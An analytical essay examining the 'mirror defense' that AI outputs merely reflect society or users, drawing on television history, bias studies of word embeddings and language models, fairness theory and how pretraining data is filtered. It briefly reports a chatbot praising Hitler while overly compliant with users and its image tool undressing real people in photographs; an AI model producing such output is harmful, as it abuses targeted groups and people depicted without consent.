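# The AI-as-Mirror Defense and Its Limits in Explaining Harmful Model Behavior

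## What the mirror defense says and where it comes from

When an AI system produces something offensive, biased or dangerous, the people who built or defend it often use the mirror defense. They argue that the output only reflects society or the user, so the maker is less to blame or not to blame at all. The society version might be used, for example, when an image generator draws a woman nearly every time someone asks for "a nurse". Its maker may reply that most nurses are women, as are most nurses in photographs, so any objection should be to society. The user version might be used when a chatbot writes a page of abuse about an ethnic group at a user's request. Its maker may reply that the chatbot only did what the user asked. Google used the society version when it answered complaints about its autocomplete suggestions by pointing to what other people had typed into the search box. Elon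 Musk used the user version in July 2025, when he said that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, had praised Hitler because it was too compliant with its users.

### Four premises in one image

Getting from "the system reflects" to "the maker is not to blame" takes four premises:

1. The source premise: the harmful pattern already existed, in society or in the user's input.
2. The fidelity premise: the system passes the pattern on without strengthening or changing it.
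3. The no-choice premise: the developer did not select what the system reflects and could not reasonably have prevented it.
4. The excuse premise: whoever only passes a harmful pattern on is not responsible for the harm.

The first two are factual, and researchers can test them by comparing what goes into a system with what comes out. The third is partly factual and partly a judgment about how much care the public can reasonably ask of a company. The fourth is moral, so measurement cannot settle it.

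The mirror defense needs all four premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 in 100 nurses are women and that the generator draws a woman 99 times in 100. The source premise holds because the imbalance is real, but the fidelity premise fails because the generator has cut the share of men from 15 in 100 to 1. Society may be responsible for the 85 women, but not for the other 14. Even if the generator drew women exactly 85 times in 100, the no-choice premise would fail if its maker had an inexpensive way to vary the pictures and decided against it. The fourth premise is open to doubt even when the first three hold. A grocer who sells a sealed tin of spoiled meat didn't spoil the meat or change it, and couldn't see inside the tin. In much of the United States, a customer who gets sick can still collect damages from the grocer, partly on the principle that whoever profits from selling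 a product should bear some of its risk.

The mirror defense can fail as an excuse and still be a decent explanation. In the invented case, society accounts for most of the imbalance, and an engineer who wants to repair the generator needs to know that, because a lopsided archive requires a different fix from a model that exaggerates. The weaker form of the defense, that the maker is less to blame, may also hold for the part of the behavior that the premises cover.

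"Society" in the mirror defense can mean what people do or what they write down and photograph. An image generator can match the existing pictures of nurses while misrepresenting who works as a nurse in hospitals. The society and user versions of the defense also do not combine into a stronger one. If a user types "a nurse" and the generator produces a woman, the user version cannot explain the result, because the user did not ask for a woman. The society version cannot explain a slander that nobody had thought of before a user talked a chatbot into it. A company that switches to the other version whenever the first is challenged must establish all four premises again.

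### Television, the web and Facebook

The mirror defense was used for television before it was used for AI. In June 1968, days after the assassination of Robert Kennedy, President Lyndon Johnson set up the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence. Its hearings on the mass media centered on whether portrayals of violence cause violence. *News From Nowhere* (Epstein, 1973), a study of how the three American television networks made their news, collected the executives' replies to their critics. ABC's president, Leonard Goldenson, told the commission that complaints of distorted news came from Americans' reluctance to accept what they saw in "the mirror we have held up to our society". Robert Kasmire, a vice president of NBC, called television "a mirror of public attitudes and preferences" as well as of society. Some critics agreed, including Jack Gould of the *New York Times*,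 who hoped that Congress would not investigate a mirror because it disliked the images.

Epstein studied how network news was made. Over five months, ten film crews based in five cities produced at least 90 percent of the national news on NBC's evening program. Network editors usually kept less than 5 percent of the film the crews shot, and less than half of NBC's news film showed events on the day they happened. The most telling example is Vietnam. In November 1968, after Johnson halted the bombing of the North, the program's executive producer told the staff that the story was now the negotiations. Combat film kept arriving from Saigon almost every day for two months, but the producers used it only three times. A year earlier, with about the same number of American combat deaths, they had used it three or four times a week. The producer's idea of the story had changed much more than the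 events being filmed.

So the source premise held for television news, since the war was real, but the fidelity and no-choice premises did not. Epstein thought a searchlight was a better comparison than a mirror because somebody points it, though that comparison still left out the editing. He did not adopt the opposite view, popularized by Vice President Spiro Agnew, that a handful of men picked the news as they pleased. Local stations could refuse a program, the government licensed broadcasters, and budgets and routines ruled out many stories before any editor saw them, so an organization could make a choice that no single person in it had made.

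The mirror comparison also helped the networks make questions about selection look pointless. According to an NBC memorandum that Epstein prints, when a member of the commission's staff asked the networks to help analyze how they had chosen their film of racial riots, the president of CBS News told him to go to hell. Yet the networks could describe their choices in detail when it suited them. In October 1968 Alfred Schneider, a vice president of ABC, told the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence that blaming television for society's ills was "an easy answer". He then explained that ABC's editors reviewed each entertainment program from the script to the final cut and could ask for changes. That review did not cover news, so Schneider did not contradict Goldenson, but his testimony fits badly with the idea of a network as a mirror. Not every broadcaster needed the comparison.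 In a speech he gave in Rome as head of the BBC, reprinted in his book *The Third Floor Front*, Hugh Greene traced decisions about what to broadcast back to "the conscience of the programme director".

Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and by then Google's "chief Internet evangelist", compared the web to a mirror in 2007. He was in Bangalore that February, according to Parthasarathy (2007) in *Internet is beyond political control*. Google's social network Orkut was facing criticism and lawsuits in India, where some users had run campaigns against the country and its revered historical figures. Computerworld's *Internet is a reflection of society, Cerf says* reports that he told reporters there that for someone who dislikes what a mirror shows, "it does not help to fix the mirror". He said internet companies were working hard to prevent abuse, but the problem was more social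 and economic than technical. In August, after some British Conservatives had proposed limits on the sites that young people could use, he repeated the argument on BBC radio. According to Collier (2007) in *A Net founder comments on social Web*, he reasoned that users contribute most of what is on the network, so what appears there is "a reflection of the society we live in".

For a site like Orkut, the source premise is close to a plain fact because a person wrote every post. The two versions of the defense are also the same there, since the users are the society. With a chatbot, the two versions differ because the millions of people whose writing trained the model are not the person typing. Neither they nor the user wrote the sentence that appears on the screen, so the source premise can cover only the pattern behind that sentence or the request for it.

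In July 2020, Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs and communications, was answering critics and uneasy advertisers after the company had left up controversial posts by President Trump. He wrote in *Facebook Does Not Benefit from Hate* that platforms like Facebook "hold up a mirror to society", and that with more than three billion people using the company's apps, everything good, bad and ugly would turn up there. Quoted alone, this is a clear example of the society version of the defense. But Clegg used the mirror to explain why hateful posts exist, and he accepted a duty to deal with them. His next sentence says that this puts "a big responsibility" on Facebook and other companies to decide where to draw the line.

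The rest of the essay supplies evidence against the no-choice premise. Facebook had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. It was finding nearly 90 percent of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, up from 24 percent little more than two years earlier. Society had not changed enough in that time to explain the increase, which came from changes in the company's methods. Clegg does not discuss how Facebook ranks the posts it leaves up, which is where a critic would look for distortion.

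### A mirror with a maker

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who has also worked as an AI ethicist at Google, turned the same image against the industry in *The AI Mirror* (2024). In an interview with New Humanist, she compared the mirror's surface to the algorithm and the light to the data. Just as a mirror's physical properties determine how it returns light, she explained, an algorithm's mathematical properties determine how it returns language. People who use the mirror as a defense tend to forget that someone shaped the algorithm.

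The MedHum essay *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* quotes the book's point that real mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort". All three are failures of fidelity, and occlusion also weakens the source premise. The data hold what some people thought worth recording, and many others left little trace, so the "society" in the mirror is only part of society. Vallor adds that commercial firms control what the mirror faces and what it shows, which conflicts with the no-choice premise. The metaphor can suggest where to look for distortion, but only measurement can show whether a particular system distorts anything. In the interview, Vallor also maintained that such systems never reason and can only return the past. Those claims have held up poorly, but the point about distortion does not depend on them.

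Daniel Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, found Vallor's book "heavily tilted towards the critical". Story argued that if AI is a mirror, it belongs with rituals, memoirs, historical fiction and the other devices through which people look at themselves, and that Vallor spends too little time on its possible benefits. Story also doubted that people will stay confused about what they are looking at. Arthur Conan Doyle believed the Cottingley fairy photographs were real, but people have since learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. The first objection has some force, because a model that reproduced a prejudice exactly could show researchers where the prejudice lies, and by Story's own account Vallor accepts that AI can bring hidden injustices to light. But that benefit does not by itself excuse a product that passes the prejudice on to its customers.

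Luke Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, drew a distinction that fits the two versions of the defense rather well. A chatbot that gives way whenever its user insists resembles a hand mirror, and may feed the user's vanity as one does. But it also reflects much more of society than a hand mirror could, so its users can learn about the world outside their own heads. Fernandez thought Vallor most convincing on bias, where the argument is that designers' values enter a technology through their choices.

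### Where a developer makes choices

Those choices come at several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than a hundred independent experts contributed, describes them plainly.

First, developers select data by gathering a huge number of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates, filtering out some harmful material and adjusting the balance of topics and sources. The model learns about society only from the remaining data in its first round of training.

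That round is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or images. For text, roughly, the model takes in a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, which may be only a piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples.

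The mirror metaphor fits pretraining better than any other stage of training. Suppose that in the training text the words "the nurse said that" are followed by "she" in a fraction *q* of cases and by "he" in the rest, and that the model gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the probability 1 − *p*. The standard penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is therefore −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the text has "she" nine times in ten, the model minimizes its penalty by giving "she" a probability of 0.9. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to match the selected text, not the world, and a real model only approaches an exact match.

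A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also have people compare or rate its answers, and commonly use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as the raters would. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can take the raters' place. Training now pushes the model toward answers that score well rather than toward the frequencies with which people say things, so an answer that one writer in a thousand would have given can become the model's usual one. Developers have a large influence on what scores well because they write the raters' instructions and choose the tests.

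The remaining choices concern the product around the model. A system prompt consists of instructions that the developer places before the user's message, usually where the user cannot see them. It can set a tone, a persona or a list of forbidden subjects, and the developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Developers also decide which features to attach, such as web access, a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, or an image editor like the one Grok's users used to undress real people in photographs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system for this reason, describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and other software.

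After release, developers often collect feedback and correct the problems users report. This matters for the no-choice premise because a harm that nobody could have foreseen at release can become a known fault within months. Responsibility may also fall on more than one firm. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model had no say in the training data, but it wrote the chatbot's instructions and decided to offer it to customers.

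Some developers publish a good deal about how they build their models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of the most advanced ones as limited, and disclosure about training data as patchy. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since companies have trade secrets to protect. But testing the fidelity premise properly requires comparing a model's output with its training data, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps the data private.

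## The case for the defense: models do reproduce patterns found in society

Outsiders who can't see a company's training data can still compare its model with society, because censuses, labor statistics and opinion surveys are public. These comparisons are the best evidence for the society version of the mirror defense. They strongly support the source premise and partly support the fidelity premise.

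### Word associations and a century of census data

The earliest of these comparisons used word embeddings, a technique older than today's chatbots. An embedding program processes a large body of text and assigns each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that defines a direction. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. For instance, the program places "France" close to "Austria" and "Italy" based on text alone.

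In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016; published in *Science* in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan asked whether word vectors also contain human prejudices. They took vectors that the developers of GloVe, a popular embedding program, had trained on some 840 billion words of web text. They built a test modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People tend to be faster when female names share a key with "family" than with "career", and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association.

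Vectors have no reaction times, so the new test uses the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Given a word *w*, a list *A* of female words and a list *B* of male words, the association score is

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.6 with "she" and 0.5 with "woman", but 0.3 with "he" and 0.2 with "man". Its score is the female average minus the male average, 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, which leans female. If "engineer" averages 0.25 with the female words and 0.45 with the male ones, its score is −0.20. To compare two sets of words, Caliskan and colleagues subtracted the average score of one set from that of the other and divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. For sets of equal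 size, this effect size can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if all the words within each set have the same score.

In the word vectors, male first names lay closer to words like "salary" and "executive", and female names closer to "home" and "wedding". The effect size was 1.81, compared with 0.72 in the human test. Caliskan and colleagues warn that only the direction of the two results is comparable, because the "subjects" in their test are words, so the larger number doesn't show that the vectors were more sexist than the people. Some of the other associations were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, but European-American names also had pleasanter associations than African-American ones. A crude program that rated film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would therefore give a lower score to a review that mentioned African-American names.

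The most useful result for the defense is that a model's gender stereotypes about jobs roughly matched actual employment. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations, from plumber to hygienist, on how strongly the model associated them with women, then compared the scores with the percentage of women in each job in American labor statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

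However, a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose women hold 20, 50 and 80 percent of the posts in three jobs, and an image generator draws women 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time for those jobs. The correlation is 1, even though the generator has exaggerated both imbalances. Separate measures of bias amplification are needed to detect this. Caliskan and colleagues also noted that programs like GloVe "substantially amplify" the signal in raw counts of which words occur together.

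*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison over time, using a separate embedding for each decade of American English from 1910 to 1990 and comparing each with census data. In every decade, the names of jobs with a larger share of women lay closer to female words. A given association score also corresponded to about the same percentage of women regardless of the decade. As women entered more occupations after the 1950s, the average association shifted toward female words.

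The embeddings also reflect past attitudes. In the 1910 embedding, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames include "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they include "inhibited" and "passive", which are milder but still stereotypes. The adjectives associated with women changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. Engineers' biases alone would not easily explain why a program written in this century reproduced the attitudes of 1910.

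Two other results fit the defense less well. In the decade-by-decade embeddings, a job with equal numbers of men and women still lay closer to the male words. The text also contained more stereotyping than employment could explain. Garg and colleagues had ratings from American crowd workers of how stereotypically male or female each job was. They calculated how far each job's rating and its gender association in the embedding departed from what its actual share of women would predict. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.81, so when people thought of a job as more female than it was, its vector usually leaned the same way. The ratings accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in the embedding, compared with only 45 percent for the actual shares of women.

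### Eight models in four countries

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in modern language models. To learn what people believe, the team, based largely at the World Bank, first recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States, where official statistics are plentiful. Respondents rated who performs each of 22 roles in their country, on a five-point scale from "almost always" men to "almost always" women. The roles included occupations such as engineer and cook, and domestic tasks such as grocery shopping.

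The American answers correlated with labor statistics at 0.95. The correlation for the Indian answers was only 0.42, but it was 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and secretary. The mismatch came from informal work, where official surveys tend to miss women, so the respondents may have been more accurate than the statistics. Beliefs also varied by country, with Americans thinking of secretaries as women and Indians thinking of them more often as men.

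Kazemi and colleagues then tested eight models on the same roles: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, four other general-purpose models, and three adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. When asked the survey question directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated with local opinion at 0.81 on average. These models had absorbed stereotypes and learned which country held each one, and this is strong support for the mirror defense.

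The researchers then asked the models for media, such as a script for a short video about an Indian person working as a doctor. The prompt didn't specify the character's gender, and another model recorded the gender used in the script. The scripts matched the survey less closely than the direct answers had, and more of their characters were male. Averaged over the 22 roles, the share of men was 44 percent in the five general models' direct answers and 66 percent in their scripts. Studies of film and television have found a share of about 75 percent. Cooks changed most, from 16 percent male in the direct answers to 79 percent in the scripts.

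The results depended heavily on the language of the prompt. The table gives the male share for all the models that Kazemi and colleagues tested in each language. A script with no clearly male or female lead counts as half.

| Country and language | Men, asked directly | Men, in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
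| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The increases in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili were clearly larger than chance would produce. The American increase was borderline, and the other four could be due to chance. A company that tested its model for Indian users in English alone would have found little to worry about.

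Kazemi and colleagues favor the explanation that models asked for fiction imitate fiction. Film scripts and subtitles make up much of the narrative text available online in Yoruba, and in one study of 232 Nigerian films only 18 percent of the female characters had paid work. UlizaLlama3, the Kenyan model, offers some support. Its developers had trained it on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only one of the eight models whose scripts became more female, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers did not examine the models' training data, and the resemblance to film is only between averages. By their scoring, about 58 percent of the doctors in the models' scripts were men, compared with 84 percent in the international sample of films they cite. For legislators the figures were about 67 and 90 percent. Counting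 unclear leads as half explains some of the gap, but the scripts still resemble film only loosely.

So a defender who says that a model reflects "society" could mean at least three things: who does a job, who people think does it, or who films show doing it. The Hindi scripts match Indians' survey answers poorly and match films better. A defender who picks the comparison after seeing the output can usually find something it resembles, so the fidelity premise means little until the defender specifies what the output is supposed to reflect.

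### The argument for showing the world as it is

A defender can accept all this and reply that developers should still aim for the true figures, however unflattering. Silk (2024) considers this argument in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, written after Google's Gemini generated images of multi-ethnic Nazi soldiers. Women run about 10 percent of Fortune 500 companies. If search results and generated images showed far more women in charge, Silk argues, the public might not realize how unequal business is and would be less prepared to change it. Silk applies similar reasoning to crime data from biased policing, where correcting the data should not distract anyone from correcting the policing. Silk leaves the question open, seeing a moral risk in either choice.

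A developer that departs from the existing share of female executives also has to choose another, such as half or the share among business graduates. Each choice expresses a view of how society ought to be, and the product's users had no say in it. Kazemi and colleagues clearly want less skewed scripts, but they concede that a model tuned toward balance "imposes its developers' values" on the places that use it.

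Correcting the models with instructions can be clumsy. Without special instructions, GPT-5.1's scripts correlated with local opinion at 0.45. Telling it to balance the genders lowered the correlation to −0.22, so the roles people considered most male tended to go to women. Telling it not to default to a male protagonist gave −0.09. Seven of the eight models overshot toward women under these instructions, and asking for the country's actual demographics did not reliably improve the results.

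Correcting a model's bias may also carry a legal risk in the United States. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, points out that the Supreme Court has moved toward "anticlassification", the doctrine that discrimination law should prohibit treating people differently by race or sex, even to undo past injustice. Methods that set different thresholds for different groups could conflict with this doctrine. Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, also calls AI a mirror, but sees this as a reason to study the society it reflects and to make the models fairer.

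The argument for accuracy is a good one when somebody wants a fact. If a student asks what percentage of chief executives are women, the right answer is the true one, and softening it would not help women. But a single picture of "a chief executive" cannot show a percentage, so a person who sees one learns nothing about the Fortune 500. Over many pictures, accuracy would require a woman in about one of every ten, so the argument counts against a generator that never draws one, and against the Hindi scripts as well.

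### Two assumptions about the same data

Accuracy poses a harder problem because developers learn about the world mostly from records. Xiang gives the example of StreetBump, a 2012 phone app that detected potholes in Boston from the jolts to people's cars. Poorer neighborhoods had fewer smartphones, so the app recorded fewer of their potholes. A model that reproduced those data perfectly would have sent repair crews to the wrong streets.

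Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They distinguish a "construct space", which holds the qualities that a decision is really about, from an "observed space", which holds what somebody has measured. For a college, the first might contain ability and perseverance, and the second exam scores and school grades. In each space a distance measures how alike two people are. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who wants to reason about it has to make an assumption, and Friedler and colleagues set out two:

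- "What you see is what you get": the distances in the two spaces differ by no more than a very small amount, so people who look alike in the data are alike.
- "We're all equal": in the construct space, every group has almost the same distribution of qualities, so a large gap between groups in the data comes from how the data arose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group averages 600 on an entrance exam and another averages 560. If the exam measures preparation accurately, the gap is real, and a college that admits by score treats similar applicants similarly. If the groups are equally prepared, the exam underrates the lower-scoring group by 40 points relative to the other, and the college repeats that error in its admissions. The scores are the same in both cases, so a larger sample of them would not show which assumption is right. Other evidence can help. For example, Friedler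 and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American students. Each assumption may also be partly right, with 15 of the 40 points reflecting a real difference and 25 reflecting error in the exam.

Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different procedure. If the data show people as they are, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. If the groups are equal, it can avoid discrimination by giving them similar results. Choosing the wrong assumption does harm in either case. If the groups really do differ in preparation, equal admission rates would disadvantage the better-prepared one, which is what defenders of accuracy fear. Admission by a distorted score disadvantages the group whose scores the distortion lowered.

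The right assumption also depends on whether the college means to reward achievement or potential, which is a value choice. An exam might accurately measure what applicants have achieved by age 18 but be a bad measure of the potential they were born with, so its scores might "show the world as it is" for one purpose and not the other. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that disputes that seem to be about formulas often come down to these assumptions.

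*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the two assumptions to criminal records. To illustrate its example with invented numbers, suppose that in each of two groups, 30 of every 100 people released from prison commit another crime, but police arrest 20 of those 30 in one group and only 10 in the other. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as twice as dangerous as the second. It would accurately mirror police records but be badly wrong about crime, because both groups reoffend at the same rate.

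### Perfect copies of past decisions

When the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades toward their schools' past results. Strong students got lower marks than they deserved if earlier students at their schools had done badly. After a public outcry, officials raised the marks in line with teachers' predictions. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, argues that the algorithm did not malfunction and that its data "mirrored society as it exists, for better or worse".

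Wachter and colleagues use the case to introduce a test for measures of fairness. A measure is "bias-preserving" if a perfect predictor, one that reproduces every outcome in its training data, would always satisfy it, and "bias-transforming" if such a predictor might fail it. Suppose a firm considered 100 men and 100 women and hired 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A program that copies each decision makes no errors about either sex. It therefore satisfies "equalized odds", a widely used measure under which predictions must not depend on sex among people with the same recorded outcome. It fails "demographic parity", which here would require hiring men and women at the same rate. Equalized odds preserves the firm's bias because it treats the old decisions as correct, whatever the reasons behind them.

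A defender will object that using demographic parity imposes somebody's values. It does, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on the view that some existing inequality is wrong, so a reader who rejects that view can reject their conclusion. But using equalized odds also imposes values, namely those of the firm's former hiring managers. To use a bias-transforming measure, people must decide openly which disparities to keep, while a bias-preserving one lets them keep the old disparities without discussing them. These measures apply to decisions about individuals, so they carry over to chatbots and image generators only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for pretraining, which also treats its data as correct.

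### What is left of the argument

The argument succeeds against accusations of malice. A developer who never thought about gender would still end up with a model that associates nurses with women, so a stereotype in the output is weak evidence that anyone wanted it there. Caliskan and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether a person's prejudiced decision could come from absorbing the language alone before looking for a more elaborate explanation. They add that explaining where prejudice comes from does not justify prejudiced behavior.

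Showing the world as it is also remains a sensible default for factual questions, provided that the developer says which facts it means. But this default is not neutral, because somebody has to choose whether the model should reflect the workforce, opinion polls, film archives or past hiring decisions, and from which country and year.

A model that matches society in one year may not match it later. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, warned in a release from the University of Bath (2017) that AI may perpetuate historical patterns "which we might be trying to move away from". Developers often switch off learning when they release a product, as Caliskan and colleagues point out, so its associations stay fixed while society changes. An unchanged embedding that matched American jobs in the 1950s would have been well out of date by 1990.

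## How developers choose the data a model learns from

The training data for most large models come mainly from the web. Published methods are enough to show whether developers select what a model reflects. The other half of the no-choice premise is whether developers could reasonably have prevented a harm, which depends on whether they can remove harmful material and what drawbacks removing it would have.

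### The web before any model learns from it

Some online data is distorted before a developer chooses it. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared the ages of women and men in online images. They collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbor". Three coders judged the gender and age of every face, and on average they judged the women to be younger. Coders can misjudge ages, so the team also used dated photographs of celebrities with known birthdays. In these photographs, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

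American census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between working women and working men. The researchers had no census figures for age by both sex and occupation, so they compared average ages in five broad industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year studied, but in Google's images the men were older.

Five averages allow only a coarse comparison, and celebrity photographs probably reflect casting more than employment. Google's ranking affects which pictures appear first. But software that estimated ages in a separate sample of faces from across the web also found the women to be about five years younger than the men, so ranking can't fully explain the age gap.

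Online text has the same slant. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, roles more strongly linked to men were also more strongly linked to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. In 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. The researchers call this amplification, but they did not compare ChatGPT with its own training data, so the résumés don't show whether the model exaggerated what it had learned. For this stereotype, the source premise holds only if "society" means the web rather than the workforce.

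The people who write online are an unusual sample too. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite 2016 figures showing that 71 percent of Reddit's users were male and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, located the servers for 175,000 pages from a widely used English collection and found that just over half were in the United States. For every 100 pages hosted there, there were 3.4 hosted in India and 0.03 in Nigeria, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites may use foreign servers, so the real gap is probably smaller.

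The people whom web pages mention are no more representative. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified people named in samples of English web pages from August 2024. Two thirds were Western men, and only 4 percent were "post-colonial" women, a group that includes women from formerly colonized countries and women from minorities such as African Americans. They counted only people they could match to Wikipedia, so the results reveal little about less famous people. The mirror defense is correct that AI developers did not cause these imbalances.

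### From web crawl to training set

Developers rarely train on the raw web. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive that gains a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. Google researchers built a training set called C4 by filtering the April 2019 snapshot, and Dodge and colleagues later documented what the filters removed. Language-detection software identified about 1.1 billion pages as English. The filters then dropped lines that didn't end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word on a blocklist. After filtering, 365 million pages remained, with about a ninth of the original tokens.

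Even the language check affects whose writing is included. C4 kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be English. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), such detectors are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so pipelines that depend on them lose much of that writing.

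The blocklist was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it included "sex" as well as slurs. A single match removed the whole page. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other pages were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

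The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough, because they came from a program that estimates a page's dialect from its words and had learned the dialects from tweets. The blocklist explains only a small part of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07 percent of the finished collection. Restoring the removed pages would raise that to only about 0.1 percent. The rest of the shortage came from the web itself or from earlier filters.

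Quality filters attract less suspicion because they seem like routine cleanup. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text, then discarded pages too unlike the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor's separate effect was modest. Doubling local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in a school's average score, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

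The filter also measured quality poorly. It scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. Student opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, but they want developers to explain which texts they prefer and why.

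Newer filters have a similar weakness. Developers now often have a language model rate sample pages for educational value, then train a smaller classifier on the ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rephrasing a text in Wikipedia's style can raise the score such a classifier gives it. Developers must also choose a cutoff score. The experiments in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept only the top-scoring 10 percent of the data in each language.

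Different filters remove text about different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to the same web pages. A blocklist removed 4.2 percent of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3 percent of those that named Western men. A quality filter modeled on Reddit-linked pages removed 33.1 and 44.6 percent, respectively. Two teams could therefore filter the same crawl in ordinary ways and end up with datasets that represent society differently.

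Developers then decide how often each remaining text appears in the training data. Most remove duplicates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam did so to reduce the risk of memorization, and they also filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data. If 10,000 websites copy the same insult, a model could see it once or 10,000 times, depending on whether duplicates are removed. A developer could defend either count as accurate, because one measures what people have written and the other measures how far it has spread.

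The last step is to weight the sources. Filtered Common Crawl supplied about 60 percent of GPT-3's training data, Reddit-linked pages 22 percent, two book collections 8 percent each and Wikipedia 3 percent. These weights help set the frequencies that the model learns to match. Imagine that "she" follows "the nurse said that" 95 percent of the time in novels and 70 percent of the time in nursing journals. If novels supply a share *w* of these phrases and journals supply the rest, the overall frequency is

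*q* = 0.95*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*)

By lowering *w* from 0.8 to 0.2, which reduces *q* from 0.90 to 0.75, the developer changes the model's target without editing any of the text.

Real sources differ in this way too. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2 percent for "Jewish" and 65.7 percent for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A model trained on C4 also favored Jewish people over Arabs when asked to guess, for instance, which of two women was a bad driver. The researchers suggest that choosing different sources might reduce this preference, though they did not prove that the text caused it.

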